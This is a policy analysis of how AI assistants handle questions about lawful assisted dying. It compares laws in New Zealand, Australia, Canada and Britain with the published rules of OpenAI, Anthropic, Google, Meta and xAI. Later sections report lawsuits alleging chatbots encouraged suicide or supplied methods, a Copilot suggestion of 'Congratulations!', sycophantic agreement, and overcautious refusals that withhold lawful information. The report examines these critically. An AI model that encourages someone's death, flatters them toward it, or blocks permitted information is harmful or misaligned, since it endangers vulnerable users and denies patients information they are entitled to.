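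After a request, two independent clinicians assess the patient. Health Canada expects them to explore her physical, psychological, social and existential suffering, and to check that the request fits her values and has lasted. She must have considered it in a period of stability rather than crisis. They must also tell her what could relieve her suffering, including palliative care. If her death is not reasonably foreseeable, they must also offer consultations with relevant services, which Health Canada says include housing and income support. This partly answers the objection that poverty can drive a request, though a patient who is told about housing support may still not get housing.

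Canadian doctors keep far more records of assisted dying than of an ordinary consultation. For example, they document their reasoning about the patient's capacity, and in Ontario they report every assisted death to the coroner. These records let someone else check what happened. No coroner reviews an AI company's logs, so a company that kept similar records would hold very sensitive data without giving the patient that protection.

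Travel between provinces is also an issue in Canada. Ontario advises patients to ask a clinician how to obtain MAID outside their home province. Alberta has passed an act that would stop its doctors from referring patients elsewhere for an assessment.

### Who may raise the subject first

| Place | May a doctor mention assisted dying before the patient does? |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | No |
| Victoria, until 18 April 2027 | No |
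| Victoria, from 19 April 2027 | Yes, while discussing end-of-life care |
| Western Australia | Yes, if the doctor also explains treatment and palliative care |
| Most of Canada | Yes, with patients who may be eligible |
| Alberta, once its act takes effect | No |

Doctors in New Zealand must not suggest assisted dying or start any discussion that is "in substance" about it, according to Medical Protection (2021), which advises and indemnifies doctors. A patient who asks only what his options are will hear about palliative care but not assisted dying. Staff can discuss assisted dying once he has raised it himself and they have documented that he did, according to *Update on Assisted Dying Services* (2025).

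Jessica Young of Victoria University of Wellington led interviews with 46 New Zealanders who had sought assisted dying, and with their family members. Interviewees described low public awareness, confusion about who qualifies and health workers who did not refer them on. News Wire's *Study of 46 New Zealanders who sought assisted dying* (2026) also links the ban to trouble with the first phone call, when a clinical advisor rings the person back. All 46 had found out about the service, so the study probably understates how many patients never hear of it. It also could not show how many people the ban protects from pressure.

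Victoria had a similar ban from the start, which critics called the "gag clause". Hospital + Healthcare's *Victoria accepts voluntary assisted dying recommendations* reports that the state government decided to lift it after hearing that it kept doctors from having important conversations with patients. The bill would have let any registered health practitioner treating the patient raise the subject, according to *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025* (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, 2025). In a speech to the state parliament, also titled *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, Theophanous supported an amendment because practitioners differ in experience and work settings. Parliament passed the change in November 2025. The final list of practitioners is shorter: doctors, nurse practitioners, nurses, psychologists, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners,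 according to *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*, from Victoria's Department of Health.

Alberta is moving the other way. Under the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Safeguards for Last Resort Termination of Life Act* (2026), as introduced in March, health professionals may give a patient information about MAID only if the patient asks unprompted. They may not display it publicly in health facilities. A doctor who breaks the rule must retrain after the first finding and, after the third, permanently loses the right to assess patients for MAID or provide it. *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026) reports that the act had no start date as of 11 November.

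The case for banning doctors from raising assisted dying rests on their power over patients. A patient who came about his pain may hear a mention of it as a recommendation, and a disabled patient may conclude that her doctor thinks her life is not worth living. The Government of Alberta's *Bill 18 was introduced on March 18, 2026* (2026) presents the act as protection for vulnerable people. The Catholic Register's *Doctors alarmed by Health Canada's push for MAiD talks with patients* (2025) reports that Will Johnston, a Vancouver family doctor who campaigns against euthanasia, says Health Canada's standard would "coerce" doctors into raising the subject and lead to more deaths.

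The case against a ban is that patients can't choose something they have never heard of. Health Canada tells doctors not to assume that patients know medical assistance in dying (MAID) is legal. When a doctor has reasonable grounds to think a patient may qualify, she must work out whether MAID fits his values and goals. If it does, she tells him about it or refers him to someone who will; otherwise, she leaves it out. The Canadian Association of MAiD Assessors and Providers, whose members carry out the procedure, is more cautious about leaving it out. Its *Bringing Up Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) As a Clinical Care Option* (2026) warns that people change their minds when they fall ill, and that doctors guess wrongly about religious patients. It advises doctors to ask permission first, by saying that some people in the patient's situation want to discuss MAID and asking whether he does.

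CAMAP cites a study of patients with advanced cancer in which 94.8% said that discussing the wish to hasten death (a seriously ill person's desire to die sooner) did not upset them. But asking patients whether they ever want to die sooner is different from telling them that the health service could arrange it. In another study CAMAP cites, half the patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, could imagine requesting assisted dying. None had told a doctor, though half would have liked to. This is better evidence that silence has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that the doctor should raise the subject first.

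Health Canada distinguishes telling a patient that he may be eligible for assisted dying from counselling him to consider it. That distinction depends on the doctor's intent. Opponents worry about how the patient will interpret the doctor's words, and neither study settles that dispute.

### What "raising it" would mean for an assistant

These bans apply to health professionals, so they don't cover a general chatbot. A hospital that offers patients an assistant should be more careful, because a regulator might treat what the assistant says as coming from the clinicians who set it up.

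Suppose a man in Wellington tells a general AI assistant that he has motor neurone disease and asks what his options are at the end of life. His doctor would have to leave out assisted dying. If the assistant did the same, his list would be incomplete, but mentioning it would arguably be raising the subject. Because he asked for his options, a short, neutral mention alongside palliative care and refusal of treatment seems fair where assisted dying is lawful.

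It is much harder to defend an assistant that brings up assisted dying when a user has only described pain, loneliness or the cost of care. Even the Canadian advice is meant for clinicians who have reason to think the patient is eligible, have learned what he values and have time to talk. An assistant usually has a few paragraphs of text and the user's word for the diagnosis, and it can't tell whether someone else, such as his daughter, is typing. If a user writes that he can't go on, the assistant should never suggest assisted dying, whatever the law where he lives.

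A product can also bring up assisted dying outside the assistant's reply. Many assistants suggest follow-up questions, and a button reading "Am I eligible for assisted dying?" under an answer about chemotherapy would suggest the idea to everyone who asked. A doctor who raises it has at least made a judgement about one patient. A memory feature could also bring back a remark the user made once, on a bad night months ago.

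### Objecting doctors and the duty to refer

Medical bodies disagree about assisted dying, so an assistant that tells a user what "doctors" think will usually be wrong. In 2019, the World Medical Association, a federation of national associations, declared that it firmly opposed euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide. The American Medical Association's code of ethics calls physician-assisted suicide "fundamentally incompatible with the physician's role as healer". AMA delegates kept that position in 2019, while recognising that thoughtful doctors disagree.

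Other bodies have become neutral, neither supporting nor opposing legalisation. The American Academy of Family Physicians did so in 2018, Britain's Royal College of Physicians in 2019, the BMA in 2021 and the Royal College of General Practitioners in 2025. Although neutral on legalisation, the BMA has said that assisted suicide is not a medical treatment, according to The Catholic Herald's *Assisted suicide is not a medical treatment, says BMA*. CAMAP, by contrast, describes MAID as a clinical care option.

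Nearly everyone accepts that a doctor may refuse to take part in an assisted death, but people disagree about what she then owes the patient. The World Medical Association says that no doctor should have to refer a patient for one. Ontario's medical regulator requires doctors who object to make an "effective referral", in good faith, to a professional or agency that is available and does not object. The courts upheld this rule in 2018 and 2019. Many objectors think that a referral makes them accomplices, and that a doctor who believes an act is wrong should not have to find somebody else to do it. CAMAP relies on a compromise proposed by the philosopher Dan Brock, which allows a doctor to decline if she tells the patient about the option, refers him to someone willing, and does not put an unreasonable burden on him.

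Several places ask less of objecting doctors than Ontario does. Under the College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia's *Medical Assistance in Dying* (2026), an objecting doctor tells the patient that other practitioners may be available, suggests seeing one, and transfers the patient's records if the patient agrees. In New Zealand, the doctor must disclose the objection and tell the patient that a replacement doctor's details are available from SCENZ, the official group that keeps the lists. The New Zealand Parliament's *End of Life Choice Amendment Bill* would make every health practitioner give out the assisted dying service's contact details when asked. Victoria will require much the same of doctors and nurse practitioners from April 2027. *Province moves to strengthen safeguards around assisted dying* (Cairns, 2026) reports that Saskatchewan's government introduced a bill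 in November 2026 to strengthen protection for professionals who do not want to participate.

The analogy between a chatbot that won't discuss assisted dying and a conscientious objector is weak. Conscience rules protect people from having to act against their own convictions, whereas a chatbot that declines is following training or instructions that a company chose, perhaps for legal or commercial reasons. A patient whose doctor objects can ask another doctor, but a company's setting applies to all its users at once. Most of these rules also excuse objectors only from taking part in the death and still require them to pass on some information, which is all that users ask of an assistant.

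A religious hospital that refuses to host assisted dying is a closer comparison, because it is also an organisation deciding for everyone inside it. A company whose owners sincerely object could claim similar freedom. But CAMAP holds that clinicians in such hospitals cannot withhold the fact that MAID exists, and Alberta's act would require the hospital to direct patients to accurate information about all their medical options.

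CAMAP also asks objecting clinicians to make clear that their reasons are moral or personal, not clinical. Companies could apply the same advice to their assistants. An assistant that will not discuss assisted dying should say so and name the official service, without presenting company policy as medical advice or as concern for the user's state of mind.

### Crisis lines and assisted dying services

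Assistants often respond to talk of death with a helpline number, such as 988 in the United States, 9-8-8 in Canada, Samaritans in Britain and Ireland, or 113 in the Netherlands. These services are for people in distress or thinking of suicide, and they do not assess anyone for assisted dying. A woman in Toronto who wants to know who can witness her MAID request needs a different number, unless she is also in crisis.

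Ontario's care coordination service gives information about medical assistance in dying (MAID), hospices and other palliative care at any hour, and on weekdays it can connect callers with a clinician who provides MAID. An assistant can give a user in Ontario the number without steering them towards an assisted death, because the service also tells callers about the alternatives. In Australia, Victoria's Statewide Care Navigator Service also helps people looking for information about assisted dying.

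It is less clear how a crisis line should treat a caller who wants a lawful assisted death. A responder might handle the call like any other from someone who wants to die, or suggest that the caller speak to a doctor. Suicide prevention specialists have had difficulty defining how assisted dying relates to suicide. In 2017 the American Association of Suicidology published a statement that physician aid in dying is not the same as suicide, but later withdrew the statement. The problem is most acute in the Netherlands, where someone who contacts the suicide prevention line 113 about psychiatric suffering may already have a lawful request under way.

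A helpline's general promise to listen without judgement does not make clear whether its responders will explain the law, refer the caller elsewhere or call an ambulance. Before an assistant sends users with questions about assisted dying to a helpline, the company should ask the helpline what its responders do, whichever directory supplied the number. The International Association for Suicide Prevention, whose members include researchers and crisis workers, would be sensible to ask about practice across countries.

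According to Health Canada, assessors who find a patient ineligible for assisted dying must consider referring him for suicide prevention support if they think the decision has raised his risk of suicide. An assistant can deliver the same news. If a man in Ottawa whose only condition is depression asks whether he qualifies for MAID, the correct answer as of December 2026 is no. If he had been counting on MAID, that answer may put him in more danger.

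## What AI companies' published policies say

When a patient asks for help to die, an AI assistant's reply depends mostly on general rules about self-harm, illegal activity, medical advice and distress, which sometimes conflict. British and Canadian doctors have guidance written specifically for this request.

Companies publish these rules in several kinds of document. Usage policies list what customers may not do with a product. Behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, describe how the company wants its model to answer. Announcements and help pages cover features such as helpline banners.

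These documents are incomplete. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model but not the product's other layers, and that it omits some internal policy distinctions. OpenAI also tends to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior. The company may therefore have an unpublished rule on assisted dying, and its product may not yet follow a published one.

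### OpenAI's rules on self-harm and illegal activity

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI sets the "root" rules, and nobody else can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules rank next, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses that build on the model) and then instructions from users. Much of the rest of the Spec is defaults that a developer or user can change.

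OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since October 2025, most recently on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version with the previous one and found them similar overall, with the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 rules are therefore still a reasonable guide, though a policy writer should check the current wording of the self-harm rule before relying on it.

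In that edition, OpenAI (2025) makes it a root rule that the assistant must not "encourage or enable self-harm". The assistant should tell the user that he is not alone and that people can help, and advise him to get help at once if he is in imminent danger. It should do the same when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user has not mentioned suicide. In one worked example, a user asks for suicide methods, and the assistant declines, offers sympathy, gives the 988 number for the United States and tells users elsewhere to check with local health services. In another, a user who has lost his job asks where to buy an ordinary item that he could use to hurt himself, and the assistant responds to the danger instead of telling him where to buy it. Neither user is dying of an illness, and the rule does not define self-harm.

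A hospice that builds on OpenAI's model cannot switch this rule off. OpenAI now offers developers healthcare versions of its models that can search a medical evidence index, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. That should help with questions about symptom control, but it does not settle whether applying for assisted dying counts as self-harm.

Another root rule, on illicit behaviour, requires the assistant to refuse to help once a user shows illicit intent, even if it would have given someone else the same information, because OpenAI regards helping as an implicit endorsement. For example, it will calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who says he is building one. When the intent is unclear, the assistant should usually assume the best and answer. It must never ask users to explain their intent to decide whether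 to refuse. Where appropriate, it may also explain neutrally that something is illicit and what the consequences could be.

On medical and legal questions, the Spec's default is for the assistant to give people the information they need to understand their options, stop short of regulated advice, and suggest a professional. In conversations about mental health, the assistant should let people talk, without suddenly changing its tone or announcing that it cannot discuss the subject. Root rules override both of these parts of the Spec. If two root rules conflict, the assistant should default to inaction, which for a patient means no answer.

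### The same question in Melbourne and Manchester

Suppose a woman in Melbourne writes, "I have terminal cancer; how do I apply for assisted dying?" Under the default for medical questions, the assistant would explain who qualifies in Victoria, tell her to start with a doctor, and give her contact details for the state's care navigators. The illicit-behaviour rule should not prevent this answer, because Victoria permits assisted dying and the answer includes no information about methods.

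OpenAI's self-harm rule might stop an assistant from explaining to a woman how to apply for an assisted death. Read literally, the rule forbids enabling self-harm, and the application is meant to end in her death. As a root rule, it also overrides any default that would allow the explanation. She would then get sympathy and a helpline number. OpenAI probably does not intend this, since the rule's examples concern people in crisis and OpenAI tells the model to follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter. There is also a decent argument that explaining the application enables a medical assessment, in which doctors will test her decision-making capacity and discuss other care. But a model trained on the rule's examples may well not arrive at this argument, which is one a lawyer or a philosopher would make.

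If a man in Manchester sends the same message, the first reply is easier because there is nothing for him to apply for. The assistant can tell him so, explain that anyone who helps him die may commit an offence, and describe palliative care and his right to refuse treatment. All four parts of the Spec allow this, provided the assistant also responds to any sign that he is in danger.

In his next message, the man writes that his wife has agreed to take him to Switzerland, and he asks which documents the associations there require. A student who asked this for an essay would get an answer. But the man has disclosed a plan in which his wife may break English law, so the assistant may have to refuse him under the illicit-behaviour rule. He would then learn less than the student because he was candid about why he was asking. If he had not mentioned his wife, he would have described nothing illegal,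 since neither suicide nor his own journey is a crime.

The rule also leaves open whether English law, Swiss law or the law of California, where OpenAI is based, determines what is illicit. Under a sensible reading, the assistant could repeat what the associations publish but would decline to organise the trip. Organising the trip is also roughly where the legal risk begins. People could rely on this reading only if OpenAI explicitly adopted it.

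OpenAI has also limited how far it can solve the problem country by country. For its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, it promises that localization will not override anything above the lowest level of the Spec, except for legal compliance. It also promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. The assistant can still give Victorians facts about assisted dying in Victoria. But the limit on localization seems to rule out relaxing the self-harm rule for Victoria alone, because no Victorian law requires a chatbot to explain assisted dying. If OpenAI wants lawful applications for assisted dying to fall outside the rule, it would be cleaner to write that exception into the rule for everyone.

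### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the newest Spec is organised. Two bear on a dying patient's question. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That favours telling the woman in Melbourne how the process works. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", but professional norms on assisted dying differ. The BMA and Health Canada, for example, give doctors very different advice on how much to say about it. An assistant would need to know which country's norms apply, and whether norms written for clinicians apply to it.

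The new text also has a passage on paternalism, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked or suggest that she think again, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This seems about right when a user is applying for assisted dying. The assistant can mention palliative care, but it should not withhold the eligibility rules because she might change her mind.

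The same passage is poorly suited to a suicidal crisis. Suicide prevention depends on the expectation that many people who want to die tonight will later want to live, and a crisis response acts on it before the person shares it. Presumably the self-harm rule takes priority in a crisis, which makes it very important for the assistant to judge correctly which situation the user is in.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor a reader learns from them what to do in hard cases. An example about assisted dying would be a good addition because it would show whether OpenAI applies the self-harm rule to every intended death or only to deaths outside a lawful medical process.

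### Alerts, earlier messages and young users

Some of OpenAI's safeguards are not in the Spec. In May 2026 the company introduced an optional "trusted contact" feature for adults, described in the Japanese version of its announcement, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026). A user names one friend, relative or carer. If automated systems and trained reviewers detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, OpenAI may notify the contact. The feature supplements the local helplines that ChatGPT already offers.

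The alert could bring a relative in time to help someone in crisis. But if a woman in Toronto has requested medical assistance in dying and has not yet told her daughter, her daughter could learn of it from the alert. Human review helps only if the reviewers know that such requests are lawful where she lives. OpenAI could tell them that a lawful request, without other signs of danger, is no reason to send an alert.

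OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to take earlier messages into account. ChatGPT may need to refuse a question that looks ordinary by itself if the user showed signs of distress an hour earlier. The company says it wants to connect such signals without overreacting in ordinary conversations. This approach makes sense for someone in crisis, who may well ask their most dangerous question in neutral words.

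Earlier mentions of suffering are a much weaker warning sign when the user is a dying patient. People who ask about assisted dying have often just described pain, exhaustion or dread, and unbearable suffering is one of the requirements under Dutch and Belgian law. An assistant that treats every such mention as a reason to refuse will refuse the people the law was written for. The request itself matters at least as much as what the user said before it. The assistant can still safely give information about an official process after a sad conversation, but it refuses requests for information about methods regardless of what came before.

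OpenAI added separate principles for users under 18 in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should put prevention and early intervention first when a credible risk arises, and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. Most assisted dying laws exclude minors, which limits the conflict with these principles, but the Netherlands and Belgium allow it for some minors. Dutch law involves the parents of a sixteen-year-old with cancer in the decision, so an assistant can follow both the principles and the law by answering her briefly and urging her to talk to her parents and her doctor.

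### Anthropic's constitution and prompts

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than the Model Spec does. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's approach uses principles and rules of action while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's latest revision widened the gap. The constitution has a short list of hard constraints that Claude must never break, which covers matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties but does not include suicide. Anthropic's usage policy, however, forbids customers from promoting or facilitating suicide or self-harm.

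The constitution says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. When someone wants help with a legal activity that would be dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. The woman in Melbourne could cite this principle in support of her request. But the principle concerns danger, and most people who do dangerous things, such as climbing mountains, hope to survive. Whether Anthropic would extend it to an activity whose purpose is death is a matter of interpretation, although explaining an application would be a much smaller extension than helping with the death.

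The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Among a thousand people who ask how to apply for assisted dying in Victoria, a few may be in crisis with no illness at all. They would learn from an accurate account of the process that they do not qualify, and it would give them no means of dying. The exercise gives a very different result for a question about method, because an answer could give those few people a means of dying.

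Businesses that use Claude can restrict the topics it discusses and change many of its defaults, within limits that Anthropic sets. A Catholic hospital, for example, could tell it not to discuss assisted dying. Claude should still tell a patient who asks that it cannot help with this, even if it does not say why, so that she can look elsewhere. When a life is at risk, it should also point users to emergency services or basic safety information, whatever the business's instructions. Many jurisdictions require roughly the same of doctors who object to assisted dying, but those doctors must also name another source.

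Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its own apps. The early 2026 versions instructed Claude to end a factual answer about suicide by noting that the subject is sensitive and offering to help find support, without listing services unless the user asked. If assisted dying counts as suicide under that instruction, the woman in Melbourne would get her full answer with an extra sentence at the end. That sentence is less intrusive than a helpline box, though a Swiss user who asks three factual questions may tire of the repetition. The prompts also instructed Claude not to promise that a helpline is confidential or will never involve the authorities, because practice varies. Anthropic rewrites these prompts as it releases new models, so a reviewer needs the one for the model in use.

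The helpline box comes from a separate system. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that scans conversations in its Claude app for signs of suicide risk and for fiction centred on suicide, and shows a banner when it detects either. The banner draws on a directory of services in more than 170 countries, so a user in Manchester sees a British helpline. Since the classifier detects fiction about suicide, it may well detect questions about assisted dying too.

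### Whether to ask what the user means

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on clarifying questions. The illicit-behaviour rule in OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. In tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic gives Claude credit for asking clarifying questions and for offering resources without being overbearing.

There are good reasons both for and against asking users why they want to know. If their reply decides whether they get an answer, people learn to lie, and it is insulting to ask a daughter filling in forms for her father, "Are you planning to kill yourself?" But doctors are told to find out why a patient is asking, because the reason determines what would help.

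The disagreement is smaller once we consider how the assistant uses the answer. OpenAI's ban concerns questions asked to decide whether to refuse, and elsewhere the Spec recommends clarifying questions when an action depends on the user's goals. An assistant could explain Victoria's eligibility rules first and then ask the woman how she has been coping. Her reply would affect how much support it offers, and she would gain nothing by lying because she would already have the facts. An assistant that withheld the rules until she had proved she was calm would be using the same question to decide whether to refuse.

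Anthropic's early-2026 prompts similarly told Claude not to ask safety-assessment questions of someone who seemed to be in crisis, and to state its concern directly and offer resources. So under this approach, Claude could ask "Are you asking about the process where you live?" but not go through a clinician's checklist of risk questions.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese companies

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app say that it should not produce instructions for suicide or other self-harm. This is narrower than OpenAI's ban on enabling self-harm, and it does not cover explaining who qualifies for assisted dying. Google's broader policy for its generative AI products bars content that facilitates self-harm but allows exceptions for educational and scientific purposes, among others. A reviewer could defend a factual answer about Victoria's law under either document.

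Meta's licence terms for its Llama models prohibit using them to promote or assist activities that risk death, including suicide. Its rules for Facebook and Instagram posts have at times been more precise, treating images of euthanasia or assisted suicide in a medical setting as a separate category that adults could view behind a warning screen. Those rules covered images and do not govern a chatbot's answers, but they show that a global company's policy can distinguish assisted dying from other suicide in one sentence.

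xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, forbids customers to use its service to critically harm human life, and the wording includes the customer's own life. Taken literally, that covers a lawful assisted death as well as any other suicide, so it has the same problem as OpenAI's rule with less surrounding text to help interpret it.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also have to follow government rules on how their services behave. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures for chatbots that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. The draft would require companies to have a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly announced a suicide plan, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It covered services offered to the public in mainland China, where euthanasia is illegal. A Chinese company with users in Melbourne would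 have to decide whether to use the same response there or write a different one.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has compared practice across the industry. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) provided the background for a workshop that the Partnership held in March 2026. The analysis that followed, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, sorts companies' responses into six common types. They range from helpline referrals to therapeutic techniques such as "grounding", which directs a distressed person's attention to their immediate surroundings. Grounding may steady someone in a panic, but it would not answer a question about eligibility for assisted dying.

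Partnership on AI also lists problems that companies have not solved. Risk assessments predict suicide poorly, some users do not want to be handed over to a human service, and legal mandates in different jurisdictions may contradict each other or lack evidence. Poor prediction matters most for assisted dying, because every rule that depends on whether the user is in crisis requires a judgement that nobody makes reliably.

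OpenAI and Anthropic publish the fullest rules, and the table compares them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Root rule against encouraging or enabling it | Usage policy forbids promoting or facilitating it; not among the constitution's hard constraints |
| Closest rule on lawful end-of-life information | Explain the options, stop short of regulated advice | Weigh welfare against autonomy, leaning towards autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user |
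| What a business can change | Defaults, but no root rule | Many defaults, but Claude still says what it cannot help with and gives emergency information |
| Questions about intent | Never to decide whether to refuse an illicit request | Tests give credit for clarifying questions |
| Helpline localization | Local helplines in ChatGPT; the Spec's example names only the American line | Banner with services in more than 170 countries |
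| Left to interpretation | Whether "self-harm" includes a lawful assisted death; whose law makes a request illicit | Whether respect for autonomy extends to an intended death; whether the note on suicide applies to assisted dying |

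## What goes wrong when an assistant refuses too much or permits too much

On 18 September 2026 Andrew Hastie, a senior Liberal MP, told a parliamentary inquiry in Canberra about a terminally ill man in his Western Australian constituency who was considering voluntary assisted dying. An AI system had responded to this news with "Congratulations!", "great to hear from you" and "that is wonderful news!"

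News reports disagree about who saw those words. The Queenslander's *‘Congratulations!’ AI tells user mulling assisted death* (2026) reports that a chatbot said them to the patient, who emailed Hastie about it in July. Hunt's *Andrew Hastie Says Microsoft Copilot Suggested "congratulations!"* (2026) reports that the man wrote to Hastie about his plans, and that Microsoft Copilot suggested the phrases to the MP as replies. Hunt's version fits the wording better, since "great to hear from you" is how people answer an email. Anyone citing the case should check the committee's transcript first.

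In both versions, the system seems to have detected that somebody was announcing a decision but failed to identify what the decision was. The failure had nothing to do with whether assisted dying was legal. Western Australia allows it, and the three phrases contained no information about methods and no mistake about who qualifies. Perfect knowledge of every country's law would not necessarily have prevented them, and they would have been just as bad in Manchester.

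Tools that suggest short replies may be especially prone to this. In *Smart Reply* (2016), Kannan and colleagues at Google reported that their email tool's model strongly favoured positive answers, so they had to add negative ones deliberately. Copilot may work quite differently, but a company that tests only its chat window would still miss this kind of error.

Hastie used the case to argue for AI run by Australians. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports that officials at the same hearing wanted frontier models trained or hosted in Australia for other reasons, mainly national security. Local hosting might give the government more influence over a company, but the same model would still congratulate the patient until somebody changed its behaviour.

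An assistant can make two kinds of error when someone asks about dying. A permissive error encourages the person towards death or gives them help that the assistant should have withheld. A restrictive error withholds information or support that would have been safe to give. The congratulations were permissive in tone, but if they went to the patient, they also gave him no information or support he could use.

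### Encouragement and agreement

The most serious accusations that chatbots permit too much appear in American lawsuits. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued Character.AI, alleging that its companion chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship and contributed to his suicide. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

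OpenAI has faced similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods. Lawyers filed seven more suits that November, four of them over suicides. One alleges that ChatGPT told a 23-year-old in the hours before his death that he was ready and not rushing. A mother who sued in January 2026 alleges that ChatGPT came to describe death to her 40-year-old son as peaceful and welcome.

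These are allegations, and a reviewer should check each case's docket before repeating them. OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused the 16-year-old's death, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that defence is accurate, the parents could still be right about the rest of the conversation, so counting referrals isn't a good way to measure safety.

The lawsuits concern people in crisis, several of them teenagers, rather than patients applying for an assisted death, but the behaviour they describe could also harm a patient. Anthropic defines sycophancy as telling someone what they want to hear instead of what is true or would help them. It usually means flattery about an essay or a business plan. If a person is unsure whether to go on living, though, a sycophantic assistant may agree with whichever side of the argument they happen to type.

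Suppose a man in Melbourne with advanced lung cancer writes that he is thinking about assisted dying because he doesn't want his daughters to have to nurse him. An agreeable assistant praises this as a brave and loving decision, though he hasn't made one yet. His next message sounds firmer. The assistant reads the whole conversation before each reply and tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, so it agrees more warmly. After twenty minutes he has an eloquent case for dying, but the assistant hasn't asked whether his daughters mind nursing him. A doctor following the British or Canadian guidance would have started with that question.

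Patients' wishes about assisted dying can change. Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000) interviewed 988 terminally ill Americans for *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Terminally Ill Patients and Their Caregivers*. About one in ten had seriously considered an assisted death of their own. At follow-up some months later, half of those patients had changed their minds, and almost as many others had begun to consider it. An assistant that argued against every such wish would also be wrong about many of these people. No study has followed dying patients who talk to chatbots, so the claim that a chatbot's agreement hardens their wishes is plausible but unproven.

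Assistants also help people write, which creates a less obvious risk. Many assisted dying laws require clinicians to judge whether a request is voluntary and settled. If a patient asks an assistant to improve a hesitant letter to her doctor, the assistant will probably remove the hesitation, because hesitation can look like bad writing. The doctor then reads a more certain letter than the one the patient wrote. The doctor's later interviews with the patient should reveal the doubt, but the assistant has made it harder to find. The assistant could avoid this by keeping the patient's doubts in the letter, or by asking her before removing them.

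Relatives may also ask for help. A son who wants a clear explanation of his mother's options should get one. But if he asks for a message that will persuade her to apply for an assisted death, an assistant that writes it may help him pressure her, which is what opponents of legalisation fear most. Supporters also want the request to be her own, so refusing to write the message doesn't take a side in the debate.

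### Refusals and unwanted helplines

When the woman in Perth asks how to apply for voluntary assisted dying and receives only a helpline number, she loses time, and dying patients often have little of it. Health Canada reports that 19,660 people requested medical assistance in dying in 2023 and that 2,906 of them died of another cause before receiving it. Some had probably asked very late or were still undecided, so delay does not explain every case. But a wasted week matters far more to her than to most people who get an unhelpful answer from a chatbot.

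The refusal also denies her information that might have led her away from an assisted death, since a good answer about eligibility would mention palliative care and perhaps her right to refuse treatment. A company that blocks the subject because it disapproves of assisted dying may therefore hide the alternatives from the people most likely to consider an assisted death.

*Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, by law professor Miers and law student Yeh, makes the general case against blunt crisis responses. Miers and Yeh argue that legal liability will push companies to show the 988 helpline number at any mention of distress, or to end the conversation. They say this makes some users feel ashamed and more hopeless, particularly those who already knew about the helpline and wanted something else. They add that strict moderation on social media has moved discussion of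 suicide into places with less oversight, and they expect the same to happen with chatbots.

Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 people said Replika had helped them avoid suicide. Those reports deserve attention, but the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. The claim about displacement also rests largely on analogy. Some suicide forums are dangerous, but nobody appears to have measured how many dying patients turn to them after a chatbot refuses to answer.

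Research on therapy offers better evidence that people stop disclosing when they fear the response. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Most said they feared practical consequences, above all being put in hospital against their will. A helpline banner is much milder than this, but an alert to a relative or a report to the authorities is closer to what they feared. A patient who expects an alert or report may leave out the most important information.

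The table separates what researchers have observed in chatbots from what they have only argued or observed elsewhere.

| Possible harm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Families allege it in lawsuits; the Character.AI cases settled without a finding |
| Agreement hardens a dying patient's wish | Argued; patients' wishes do change, but no study has tested the effect of a chatbot |
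| A chatbot refuses safe questions about suicide | Observed in tests |
| A refusal delays care or hides palliative options | Argued from how the services work |
| A refusal drives a patient to worse sources | Argued, mostly by analogy with social media |
| Users stop disclosing suicidal thoughts | Observed in therapy; argued for chatbots |

### What the tests have measured

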